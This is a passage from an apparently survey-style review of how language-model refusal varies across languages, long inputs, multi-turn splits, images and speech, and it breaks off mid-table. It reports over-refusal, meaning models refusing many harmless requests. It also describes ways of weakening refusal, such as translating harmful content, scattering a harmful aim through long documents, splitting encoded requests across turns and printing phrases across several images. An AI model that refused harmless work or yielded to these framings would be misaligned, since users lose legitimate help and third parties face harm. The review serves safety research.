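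These rates look much worse than those of Zhang and colleagues, whose configurations failed on 2.3 to 28.1 percent of requests over all ten languages, but the languages, the requests and the way of counting all differ. A failure rate among requests that were safe in English is hard to interpret without the reverse rate, which is how often requests that were safe in the other language failed in English.

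Suppose a model fails on a random 10 percent of 1,000 requests in English and, independently, on a random 10 percent in Welsh. Of the 900 requests it answers safely in English, it fails on 90 in Welsh, a conditional failure rate of 10 percent. The rate is the same in the other direction, so neither language is weaker. The table adds two other cases, also with independent failures. All figures in the table are percentages.

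| Fails in English | Fails in Welsh | Fails in Welsh, if safe in English | Fails in English, if safe in Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The third column is the same in every row, although Welsh is the weaker language in the top row and the stronger one in the bottom row. In general, let *a* be the number of requests that are safe in both languages, *b* the number safe only in English, *c* the number safe only in Welsh, and *N* the total. Then

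$$\text{rate if safe in English}=\frac{b}{a+b},\qquad \text{rate in Welsh}-\text{rate in English}=\frac{b-c}{N}$$

The first rate does not involve *c*, so it cannot reveal which language is weaker.

If failures were independent, the same models would have to fail on 21.9 to 44.4 percent of the requests in English for Migone's rates to show no weakness in the low-resource languages. Grok's configurations without reasoning did fail that often in the test by Zhang and colleagues, but most models fail less often. Some of the gap between English and the low-resource languages is therefore probably real, though the conditional rate does not give its size.

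The failures clustered in certain language families, and the pattern was broadly similar across the ten models. Migone warns that this shared pattern is confounded with translation degeneracy, the tendency of translations to come out garbled. A garbled translation can remove the harm from a request or make the answer hard to judge, so it could bias the results in either direction. The models also differed in which languages produced more failures, and those differences remained after every control Migone applied.

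The models' own ranking was much less stable. Migone computed the failure rates from the same answers with three ways of conditioning, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank. One likely reason is that when a model does badly in English, its hardest requests drop out of the count, so it is measured on an easier set than a model that does well. Buyers should be wary of choosing a model by its place in such a ranking. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) is an earlier report of this research, and the company has a commercial interest in multilingual testing.

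### Translating part of a request

People who speak two languages often mix them in one sentence, and testing such mixed requests can help show what in a translation weakens refusal. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), who had earlier tested five wordings of 370 requests, studied this in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. They divided each request into an instruction and its content. In "Write instructions for boiling an egg", the instruction is "Write instructions" and the content is "boiling an egg". They translated one part, both or neither into Spanish or Chinese and left the remaining words in English. After checks on meaning, 190 harmful requests remained in all versions. The table gives the percentage that got harmful help in the Spanish versions.

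| Model | Neither part | Instruction only | Harmful content only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.2 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek | 2.1 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 22.6 | 21.6 |

In the three models whose rates had room to vary, translating the harmful content alone had about as much effect as translating both parts. The results for Chinese were less consistent. Gemini gave harmful help with 9.1 percent of requests when the content was in Chinese and 5.3 percent when the instruction was. But DeepSeek's rate was 3.7 percent in both cases, and Mistral's two rates were within one percentage point of each other.

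Zhou and colleagues used refusal as their main outcome because, in a pilot, the automatic judges agreed much more about refusals than about harmful help. Gemini and DeepSeek each refused 5.3 percentage points more often when the instruction was translated into Spanish than when the content was. Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. Mistral's difference of 13.7 points was significant, but the researchers added that model after seeing the first results.

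Length could also explain the difference in refusal. The harmful content averaged 14.3 characters in Chinese and the instruction 5.3, so translating the content put more foreign text into the request than translating the instruction would. Misunderstanding is a less likely explanation. When Zhou and colleagues asked Gemini to restate the requests and kept only those it restated correctly in both versions, the differences in refusal were 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese, close to the original 5.3. Tentatively, refusal seems to depend more on recognizing the harmful words than on the language of the instruction. Spanish and Chinese both have abundant training text, so the result could be different in Javanese.

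### Comprehension, missing data and culture

Poor comprehension can hide weak refusal in a language, as it does in an encoding. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked models to state the goal of each request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered 99.2 percent of the goals in English, but only 10.0 to 48.4 percent in each of four lower-resource languages. Their harmful compliance fell from 64.3 percent in English to 52.7 percent in the other languages. Excluding requests for copyrighted text, compliance fell from 63.8 to 53.7 percent for requests the models did not understand, but stayed about level for those they did (67.9 percent in English and 71.0 in the other languages). The models still gave harmful help with more than half of the requests they could not restate. A rough idea of the request may be enough, as with the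 damaged encoded text that Li and colleagues tested.

*TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, shows a similar effect. Translation from English mainly increased deflections (answers that missed the point) and did not consistently raise harmful compliance. *MSTS* (2025), which pairs text with images, calls such answers "safe by accident". One open model gave them 5.0 percent of the time in English and 47.8 percent of the time on average in ten other languages. For GPT-4o, the figure was 7.0 percent both in English and in the other languages.

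A shortage of refusal examples would look different, because the model would understand the request and help anyway. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found this pattern in several open models. In low-resource languages, they often answered harmful requests and still answered harmless ones normally, even though their internal activity still differed between the two kinds of request.

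The shortage of safety data in other languages is well documented, at least for public datasets. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) cites an earlier review in which every public dataset for testing safety included English and only two were bilingual, both in English and Chinese. But the shortage cannot fully explain the differences between languages, because English would then be the safest, and for Grok and DeepSeek it was the least safe. English also dominates the training that makes models helpful, so those two models may be more forthcoming in it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may have set different targets for helpfulness and safety, but do not explain the mechanism. Commercial developers rarely disclose the languages in their refusal data, so the cleaner test is to fine-tune a model on refusals in one or more languages and see what changes in the others.

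Some differences between languages have causes outside the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the same answer can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another, depending on local infrastructure, institutions and social norms. Translation can also weaken a request. Native speakers reviewed 30 requests from the study by Zhang and colleagues that had flawless translations but unusually large gaps between languages. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a slur specific to the United States. In five of those 12, the translation read as less threatening or less specific than the English, or differed in formality.

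Bad translation explained only about 1 percent of the variation in τ, although it produced some of the extreme cases, including one in which "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car".

Translated English refusal data covers only the harms that were in the English data. In *TukaBench*, requests written around local circumstances exposed more failures than direct translations did, though in *How I Aligned Your Model* the effect of adapting requests to a culture varied by model. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2024 collection by Aakanksha and colleagues that labels harms as global or local. A developer can test a global harm by making the same request in two languages and checking whether the model refuses in both. A local harm may have no English equivalent, so someone who knows the place has to write the request.

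## Harmful requests in long inputs

A request can keep the same wording and language but take an unfamiliar form when it comes with a lot of other text, such as a contract or a whole book. Researchers call this feature length, but the term covers at least four different changes. A tester can surround a request with irrelevant text, move it to the start or end of the input, fill the input with worked examples for the model to imitate, or scatter the pieces of a harmful aim through a long document.

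Adding irrelevant text or moving a request within the input doesn't change the request itself, so both allow matched comparisons. Worked examples, however, give the model new evidence about how it should answer. Anil and colleagues found in 2024 that harmful compliance can rise with the number of such examples, according to *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026). When a harmful request is scattered across the input, the model can't recognize it until it has put the pieces together, so it may fail on the request even if it has no trouble with length.

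### Irrelevant and relevant text

The cleanest test of irrelevant text is a control experiment in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026). Zhang, Feng and colleagues put a neutral passage, repeated 37 times, in front of 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless requests. They tested 17 open models, five of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 22 settings. In 16 of these, the refusal rate for harmful requests changed by less than 5 percentage points. The table shows the percentage of requests refused in four settings without reasoning, including the two with the largest changes on harmful requests.

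| Model | Harmful, alone | Harmful, with filler | Harmless, alone | Harmless, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9 | 90.7 | 4.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.1 | 98.2 | 40.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.9 | 96.2 | 50.3 | 47.9 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 93.9 | 81.8 | 43.6 | 16.3 |

With filler added, Gemma refused more of both harmful and harmless requests, while MiMo refused fewer of both. The gap between the two refusal rates shrank from 72.4 to 61.1 percentage points in Gemma but grew from 50.3 to 65.5 in MiMo, so the filler did not simply make the models worse at recognizing harm. About 250 tokens of filler had most of the effect of the longest filler, which was about 1,000 tokens for Gemma and 4,000 for MiMo. These two models therefore seem to react more to the presence of extra text than to its length, though 4,000 tokens is short by current standards.

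Text related to the request seems to matter more. *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng et al., 2025) paired 1,543 risky instructions with web documents on the same subject, averaging 5,424 words. All 16 models tested, most of them from 2024, scored 12 to 61 percentage points lower for safety with the document than without it.

Part of that drop comes from the scoring. Lu and colleagues tested each instruction both before and after the document, and counted a case as safe only if both answers were safe. The average failure rate over the two positions could therefore be as low as half the published rate. Claude 3.5 Haiku failed on 10.1 percent of instructions alone and on 22.3 percent in at least one position, so its average per position could be as low as 11.2 percent, barely higher than without the document. For six of the 16 models, the figures are compatible with no increase. But Llama-3.1-8B went from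 25.8 to 86.6 percent, so its average must have risen to at least 43.3 percent. Failures in the two positions probably overlap a good deal, which would make the true increases larger than these minimums.

Lu and colleagues also gave four models random words, an unrelated document or the related one, all of the same length. Every model was least safe with the related document, and about equally safe with the other two. For GPT-4o, the 500 most relevant words caused nearly all the loss of safety, while the Llama-3.1 models became steadily less safe as the extract grew. But a related document also changes the task. Nearly a quarter of the instructions are to summarize or rewrite a text, which a model can hardly do without having it. Some instructions given without a document may have received safe answers only because there was nothing to summarize.

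### Harmful tasks padded to 200,000 tokens

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested much longer inputs in *When Refusals Fail*. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, which are models that use software tools (simulated ones, in this case). They chose its easiest version, which gives step-by-step instructions, so that lack of skill would not limit the models when there was no padding. Then they added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, factual text on the subject of the task, or descriptions of other tasks.

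When random tokens followed the task, refusal rates changed differently across models. GPT-4.1-nano's rose from about 5 percent to about 40 percent at 200,000 tokens. GPT-5's stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens, the most it could handle in the test. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 percent, but the paper gives the final rate as about 10 percent in the abstract and as half the original rate, or about 40 percent, in the results section. Because these figures conflict, they establish only that the rate fell, not by how much.

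As inputs got longer, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved, from 80 to 40 percent, and Grok's fell to zero. These drops are a reason not to conclude that length made GPT-4.1-nano safer or Grok more dangerous. A model may do less harm only because it is less able to do the task, as with encodings it cannot read.

A rough calculation shows how much of the change refusal could explain. If refused tasks score nothing, then

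$$H = (1-R)\times C$$

where *H* is the average score on harmful tasks, *R* is the refusal rate and *C* is the average score on the tasks the model attempts. For GPT-4.1-nano, 1 − *R* fell from 0.95 to 0.60. If *C* halved, as the score on harmless tasks did, *H* would fall to 32 percent of its original value. Hadeliya and colleagues did observe a threefold drop. On these figures, lost skill explains more of the apparent gain in safety than refusal does. The sum is only approximate, since a refused task could earn partial credit and the score on harmless tasks may include some refusals.

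The extra refusals may not reflect a judgment about harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them, and a test on harmless material makes this plausible. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, questions about an invented universe. Outright refusals to answer rose from 0 to between 79 and 90 percent near a model's limit on input length. GPT-4.1-nano's skill had already declined badly at lengths far below its official limit of a million tokens.

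Longer inputs also delayed some refusals. A small share of refusals came only after the model had made at least one tool call, and this share grew with input length, especially for Grok. An agent may therefore have already gathered information or sent something before refusing.

### Position and dilution

For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok, scores on harmful tasks fell more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models perform better when the instruction is close to where they start acting. They compared the positions by task score, so this too is evidence about skill and does not show where in a long input a model is most likely to refuse.

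Detection studies test the effect of position more directly, though the task is to find harmful text rather than refuse it. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave three small models lists that mixed harmful and harmless sentences. Most lists were 600 to 6,000 tokens long. The models generally found harmful sentences most reliably at the beginning of a list, and missed more of them as the lists grew.

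A longer input also makes the harmful part a smaller share of the whole. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated this dilution from the effect of length in 15 setups of guard models, which are classifiers that screen text for a chat model. When they surrounded a harmful passage with encyclopedia text, average detection fell from 76.0 percent at 256 words to 25.1 percent at 32,768. When they filled the same space by repeating the harmful passage, it fell only from 85.4 to 67.5 percent, so dilution caused most of the drop in the first test.

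The result may not carry over to refusal, because a chat model can't fulfill a request it misses, whereas a guard that misses a harmful passage lets it through.

### A harmful aim scattered through a document

Fu and colleagues gave 15 models 100 harmful requests, each in four versions. One version stated the request outright somewhere in the text. The others split its aim into two pieces that belonged together, three pieces that the model had to follow in order, or four pieces connected by an unstated idea. Every input ended with the same neutral question. The researchers either added no surrounding text or used text from old books to bring the input to 16,000 or 64,000 tokens.

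The table gives the average safety ratio, which is the percentage of answers that did not fulfill the harmful aim. Only answers with the judge's top score of 5 counted as unsafe, so partial help counted as safe.

| Length of input | Stated outright | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces and question only | 100 | 60 | 54 | 52 |
| 16,000 tokens | 96 | 46 | 43 | 40 |
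| 64,000 tokens | 95 | 45 | 41 | 40 |

The average ratio fell by 58 points, from 100 for a stated request with no extra text to 42 for one scattered across 64,000 tokens. The part due to length depends on which change comes first. Adding the text first lowers the ratio by 5 points, and scattering the aim then lowers it by 53 more. Scattering the aim first lowers it by 45 points, and adding the text then lowers it by 13 more. Having to infer the aim therefore accounts for about 78 to 91 percent of the drop.

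Even the 5-point effect of length comes mostly from one model. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 55 percent on stated requests, while the other 14 models were all still at 91 percent or higher at 64,000 tokens. The effect of length varied far more for scattered aims. Averaged over the three scattered versions, GPT-oss-120b fell from 91 to 40 percent, but Qwen3-Next rose from 44 to 60, so length does not consistently weaken refusal.

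Lost capability can't explain this failure, though it could explain the one on the padded agent tasks. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b correctly reconstructed 95 to 100 percent of comparable harmless goals, but its safety ratio for harmful ones was between 40 and 53 percent. Fu and colleagues found similar patterns in two other models.

More reasoning before the answer helped, especially in long inputs. At low reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120b's ratio for scattered aims fell from 72 percent without surrounding text to 12 percent at 64,000 tokens. At high effort it fell from 92 to 63 percent, so the loss from length shrank from 60 points to 29. In the written reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b, cases where the model assembled the aim without recognizing it as harmful fell from 72.7 percent at low effort to 13.0 percent at high effort. Written reasoning is an uncertain guide to what a model computes,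 but the two results are consistent with each other. The model has to recognize that the aim it has assembled is harmful, and this seems to take extra reasoning in a long input.

### Training on long inputs

For ordinary skills, short training examples can be enough. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) cites Gao and colleagues, who fine-tuned a long-context Llama model on short conversations and found that adding long synthetic instructions did not further improve performance on long tasks.

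In *LongSafety* (a separate project from the benchmark of the same name), Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the same holds for safety. They built 17,000 training examples averaging 40,900 tokens, and a second version with the same questions and answers but without the long text. They compared both with two standard collections of short safety data. Ordinary long examples made up half of every training mix. The table gives the percentage of safe choices on a multiple-choice test with 32,000-token inputs.

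| Safety data in the mix | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HH-RLHF (short) | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| BeaverTails (short) | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| New questions without long text | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| New questions with long text | 54.5 | 63.7 |

The standard short data barely carried over to long inputs. The new questions without their long text produced 64 percent of the full gain in Llama and 62 percent in Qwen, so most of the gain came from the kind of question, and the remaining third or so came from length. A developer who saw only the first and last rows would probably have credited the whole gain to length. The test does favor the new questions, since five of its ten task types also appear in the training data, and choosing a safe answer from a list is easier than writing one.

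In separate runs on the long data, Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens and tested them at 64,000 and 128,000. Qwen gained 15 points at both lengths, but Llama gained only 3.4 points at 64,000 and 1.4 at 128,000. Refusal learned at one length can therefore carry over to longer inputs, but how much depends on the model.

Training on long examples that contain nothing to refuse may not improve refusal. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) added long, mostly harmless encyclopedia questions to the safety training of Qwen2.5-7B. The model's harmfulness score after training was 0.05 with the long questions and 0.03 without them. The difference is tiny, but it gives no sign that practice with long text alone makes a model better at refusing.

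Harmful aims scattered across an input may need a different approach. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-tuned versions of a small reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both reached a safety ratio of 100 percent on stated requests. On scattered ones, the ratio rose from 34 percent to 82 percent in one version and 55 percent in the other. But over-refusal on ordinary harmless prompts also rose, from 1.6 percent to 41.2 and 36.4 percent, so some of the improvement may come from the models refusing more often in general.

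## Requests split over turns or put into images and speech

A request can also be split over several messages, or arrive as a picture or recording instead of typed text. Broomfield and colleagues defined what it means for a model to be equally safe across equivalent inputs, and ran matched comparisons for both multi-turn and image inputs. They then built a safeguard that rewrites unusual inputs as plain English. They tested models from 2024, so newer tests are needed to see which effects have lasted.

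### One message cut into several

For the turn experiments, Broomfield and colleagues took harmful goals from a public benchmark and used a language model to expand them into 4,136 instructions. Each model received an instruction either as one message or split over several turns. The prompts were in English but asked for the answer in encoded English, Welsh or Tamil, which made six versions of each instruction and 24,816 prompts in total.

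Every prompt also encoded the harmful words. In a trial run, unencoded requests almost never succeeded, so the researchers left them out of the main experiments. Those experiments therefore measure the effect of splitting only on encoded requests.

StrongREJECT, a judge running on GPT-4, scored each answer from 0 (a refusal or a failure to decode) to 1 (a specific and fully harmful answer). Any score above zero counted as harmful compliance, so a vague partial answer counted as much as a complete one. The table gives the percentage of harmful compliance for five models, by the language of the answer.

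| Model | Code, one message | Code, several | Welsh, one message | Welsh, several | Tamil, one message | Tamil, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 40 | 27 | 61 | 30 | 32 | 20 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 | 40 | 84 | 72 | 33 | 36 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10 | 21 | 11 | 8 | 36 | 10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 48 | 43 | 48 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 42 | 48 | 58 | 4 | 19 | 3 |

Splitting the message lowered harmful compliance in 11 of the 15 comparisons, including all five in Welsh. Three models complied more often after the split when the answer was in code, but the increase was just under two standard errors for Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. The published averages over all models, 21.0 percent for one message and 24.1 percent for several, don't show these opposite effects.

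Some of the drops probably come from confusion. Among prompts that the model had decoded, harmful compliance rose after splitting, from 22.9 to 26.7 percent when the answer needed no code and from 38.6 to 54.1 percent when it did. However, the models did not decode the same prompts in both versions, so this comparison is not strictly matched.

For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7 percent of the successful requests succeeded only when split and 8.3 percent only when whole. Chance would produce some one-sided successes, because each prompt ran only once in each version. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), an earlier account of the turn experiments, acknowledges this limitation. Chance should produce about as many in each direction, so the imbalance may be real. But the percentages are consistent with as few as 12 successes, five only when split and one only when whole. The standard errors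 for this model also imply only about 35 to 100 prompts per cell, far fewer than 4,136.

### What other multi-turn tests change

In most multi-turn tests, the tester, often another language model, writes each message after reading the last answer instead of splitting up a fixed text, so later messages add content and respond to refusals. *SafeMT* (2025) found that harmful answers generally increased with the number of turns in every model, but longer dialogues usually also contain more material. *MultiBreak* (2026) also reports a rise with more turns, but the single messages in its comparison came from a different prompt-writing method.

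A longer conversation also gives a model more chances to fail, as did drawing ten answers to each request in Klerings and colleagues' test of grammatical forms. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the measured success of multi-turn methods depends heavily on the number of tries and the choice of judge, and that repeated random tries can rival more elaborate planning. Retries probably don't explain all of that success, because *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) found that reproducing a success usually took about half of the user's messages.

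The same counting problem affects safeguards. Broomfield and colleagues screened their encoded prompts with NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's open toolkit for filtering chat messages, running on GPT-4. The filter missed 51.8 percent of the harmful prompts sent as one message and none of those sent in pieces. But a single flagged piece blocked the whole conversation, and the filter flagged 96.1 percent of harmless conversations sent in pieces.

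A clean comparison of single-turn and multi-turn requests uses the same user words in the same order, allows the same number of tries, and has the same judge score the same number of answers. The two conditions still differ, because a model that receives a single message has no earlier answers of its own to build on.

*DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) came close to this standard with 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers built 195 everyday conversations of three or four turns, most with photographs, in which an earlier step makes a later request dangerous. In one, a user cuts raw chicken on a board and later wants to slice tomatoes on it. Each model received each conversation both turn by turn and as one message with all the text and images in their original order.

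On average, the models handled the danger properly in 57.4 percent of cases when the case was presented turn by turn and in 56.2 percent when it was presented in a single message. Seven models did better with the single message and nine did worse. The largest changes were a gain of 6.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and a loss of 10.8 for MiMo-V2.6-Flash. The scoring was somewhat harder on the conversations, because a model had to be safe at every turn but gave only one answer to the single message. The users in these cases mean no harm, and the right response is usually a warning, so the test measures whether models notice danger more than whether they refuse.

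The content of the earlier messages mattered far more than their number. In 60 cases, Deng and colleagues edited one earlier message to remove the danger and left the final request and the earlier replies unchanged. Claude Opus 5.5 went along with the user's plan in 3.3 percent of trials when the danger was present and 73.3 percent when it was removed. The rate rose by 64 to 72 percentage points for the other three models in this test.

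An earlier exchange can affect whether a model refuses a request, even if it adds nothing to that request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine commercial models 60 questions about which institution of a certain kind most deserved a particular criticism. All nine models answered these questions less often when they had first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, with drops of 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points.

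An earlier refusal had less predictable effects. After refusing a more extreme version of the question, Claude Opus 5 answered the milder one 65.8 percent of the time, up from 29.3 percent when asked directly. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7 to 1.7 percent. These questions are contentious rather than dangerous. On public benchmark requests that the models had sometimes refused, no model became significantly more compliant.

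For plainly harmful requests, a harmless exchange beforehand may matter little. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that reads refusal-related activity inside a model, and its detection rate fell only from 93.0 to 89.5 percent when a harmless question and answer came first. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusal rates after one exchange and after several differed by 6.3 points on average over eight models. Four models refused more often after one exchange, and four after several. This comparison is looser because the two tests also used different prompts and tools.

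Adding longer conversations to refusal training is therefore unlikely to help by itself. The examples probably need earlier messages that change whether the last request is safe, including some that make it harmless.

### How a picture or a recording reaches the model

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector. To let it process pictures, developers usually add an encoder, a separate network that divides a picture into patches and computes a vector for each one. A smaller network, the projector, converts these into vectors of the kind that the language model uses for its tokens. Let *E* be the encoder, *P* the projector and *e* the language model's own conversion of tokens into vectors. For a picture *v* with *m* patches and a text *t* with *n* tokens, the language model receives

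$$\big[\,P(E(v)_1),\dots,P(E(v)_m),\ e(t_1),\dots,e(t_n)\,\big]$$

Speech can enter in the same way, through an encoder that computes vectors for short stretches of sound.

Refusal training on text changes how the language model reacts to certain patterns in its internal activity. If a picture of a sentence produces nearly the same patterns as the typed sentence, refusal should carry over without new training. But the model may be able to work out the request from the picture's vectors even when the patterns they produce do not trigger refusal.

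Developers of vision-language models usually rely on the safety of the underlying language model and add little safety training with images, according to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026). Many of these models can therefore be used to test whether safety training on text carries over to images. In an early comparison, *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) presented the same toxic content to three models as text and as images. For pornographic content, Qwen-VL-Chat defended against 70.6 percent of the texts but only 4.2 percent of the images. Its underlying language model defended against 73.0 percent of the texts. The other two models also defended against far fewer images than texts.

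Qwen-VL-Chat had therefore lost little of its tendency to refuse harmful text requests when vision was added, but that tendency hardly extended to requests in images. The study attributes this failure to a mismatch between the model's internal activity for images and for text in the layers that trigger refusal.

The two media share some of this internal structure. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* used text alone to find the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's internal activity whose strength correlates with refusal and partly causes it. The direction also worked for inputs with images, though strengthening it could make a model refuse harmless inputs. *SGM* (2025) reports a similar drawback. With a method for suppressing toxic output that was calibrated only on text, the vision model LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 161 of 313 answers in fewer than 50 tokens. It gave only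 three such answers with a method calibrated on images and text. The model kept 78.7 percent of its score on a general test of usefulness with the first method and 92.9 percent with the second.

Both studies altered the activity of trained models, so they are indirect evidence about training. They suggest that safety learned from text can affect how a model handles images, but less precisely than safety learned from images. A direct test would train a model to refuse harmful requests using only typed examples, then give it the same requests as images.

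### Text, one image or several images

For the image experiments, Broomfield and colleagues used language models to write 500 harmful instructions in five categories and made 13 versions of each. In the basic image versions, the harmless part of the instruction stayed in the text message and the harmful phrase was printed in one image or split across several. Other versions had colored backgrounds or added a code. The table gives harmful compliance as a percentage for the English versions with white backgrounds and no code.

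| Model | Text | One image | Several images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 1 | 10 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 13 | 37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3 | 72 | 30 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 | 23 | 26 |

Five of the six models complied more often with several images than with text. GPT-4o mini complied more often with text, and Gemini 1.5 Flash complied most often with a single image. Across all models, the published average compliance rates are 16.4 percent for one image and 28.4 percent for several. But the second average includes the coded versions, and the first appears to leave them out. Without them, the average for several images is about 24.7 percent, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to about 8.

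The scoring also makes the differences look larger than they are. GPT-4o's average StrongREJECT score rose only from 0.07 with text to 0.13 with several images, so many of the added successes were partial or occasional. The image versions also needed extra instructions on how to put the phrase together and answer it, and these instructions may have affected refusal.

Some models refused requests partly because of their format, not only because of harmful content. Broomfield and colleagues put 90 harmless requests into two multi-image formats, one with colored backgrounds and one with a code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 69 percent of these inputs and GPT-4o refused 13 percent. Claude's fairly low compliance with harmful requests therefore came with frequent refusals of harmless ones, a serious drawback for ordinary users of these formats.

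Newer comparisons do not show that models are generally more vulnerable to harmful requests printed in images. *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 272 harmful requests, each given as typed text and as the same text in an image, always with one of six framings meant to weaken refusal. The image version did not consistently raise harmful compliance, and its effect depended on the model. Wang and colleagues also calculated the compliance rate without misread requests, because a model that can't read an image may only look safer, as with encoded text. The content of an accompanying picture had a clearer effect, since pictures related to the task generally made models more compliant.

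A photograph can also supply part of a request's meaning, which makes the task harder than reading printed words. In *MSTS*, the open model MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 7.3 percent of 400 requests that combined a picture with text, compared with 2.5 percent when text alone described the same situation. GPT-4o was equally safe with both. A model can also recognize an object and still answer unsafely. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that identified a firearm in a picture but suggested how to swap its components.

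Models can seem safer than they are when a harmful request is put into an image in another language, because they may not be able to read it. In tests by Broomfield and colleagues, models complied with 8.6 percent of harmful requests in images when the language was Welsh or Tamil, compared with 22.4 percent when it was English. But the models understood only 2.8 percent of the Welsh and Tamil instructions in images, compared with 44.8 percent of those in text.

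GPT-4o's results for single images in Welsh do not fit this explanation. Its harmful compliance rate was 86 percent, the highest in the study, yet it understood only 3.6 percent of these instructions. StrongREJECT is supposed to score responses zero when decoding fails, so at least one of the two figures must be unreliable.

Other studies disagree about such combinations. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) found that, on average, languages with abundant training text were riskier when the harm was mainly in the image, and other languages when it was mainly in the text. But *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) cites work by Derner and Batistič in which putting harmful text into images substantially raised harmful compliance in languages with less training text. The results could differ because the models in that work were better at reading those images. If so, harmful compliance in these combinations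 may rise as models get better at reading such images, unless they also get better at refusing.

### Speech and the information in a voice

Refusal seems to carry over to speech fairly well. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) presented the same requests in English and Chinese as text, as clear speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds. The models refused harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, but they often protected secrets such as account numbers less well in speech. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), Phi-4's answers were slightly more toxic when the prompts were spoken, while Qwen2's were slightly more toxic when they were written.

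Refusal may transfer from text to speech partly because speech closely follows the wording of a text and some audio models take their encoder from a transcription system. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) studied refusal with 588 matched pairs of harmful and harmless recordings, in which a synthetic voice read text word for word. According to the paper, any transfer from text to speech in such a test may depend on the model in effect transcribing what it hears. The model could then refuse based on the recovered words without having learned anything about danger in sound.

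The other half of *VoxSafeBench* tests this limit with requests whose words are harmless and whose risk only the sound reveals. In one case, a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb, and the right response is to send the child to an adult. The models often answered as if an adult had asked. Leading models could usually tell that the speaker was a child when asked directly, and they responded properly when the text stated it. But they failed to act on the voice alone, even after a general instruction reminded them that the speaker and background sounds might matter.

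### Rewriting the input as plain English

If refusal works best on plain English text, a developer could convert every input to that form instead of training on every other form. The safeguard that Broomfield and colleagues built does this in two steps. First, a model rewrites the whole input as a plain English request without answering it. The main model then responds to the rewritten request. If it refuses, the user gets that refusal. Otherwise, the main model answers the original input. With *B* for the main model, *C* for the rewriter and *x* for the input, the output is

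$$R(x)=\begin{cases}B(C(x)) & \text{if } B(C(x)) \text{ is a refusal}\\ B(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Broomfield and colleagues tested the safeguard with GPT-4o as both the main model and the rewriter. They used two English versions with several images, one with colored backgrounds and one with a code, because GPT-4o had been weakest on those. The "rewriting check alone" in the table counts only refusals of the rewritten request.

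| System | Harmful requests that got harmful help or passed the check (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
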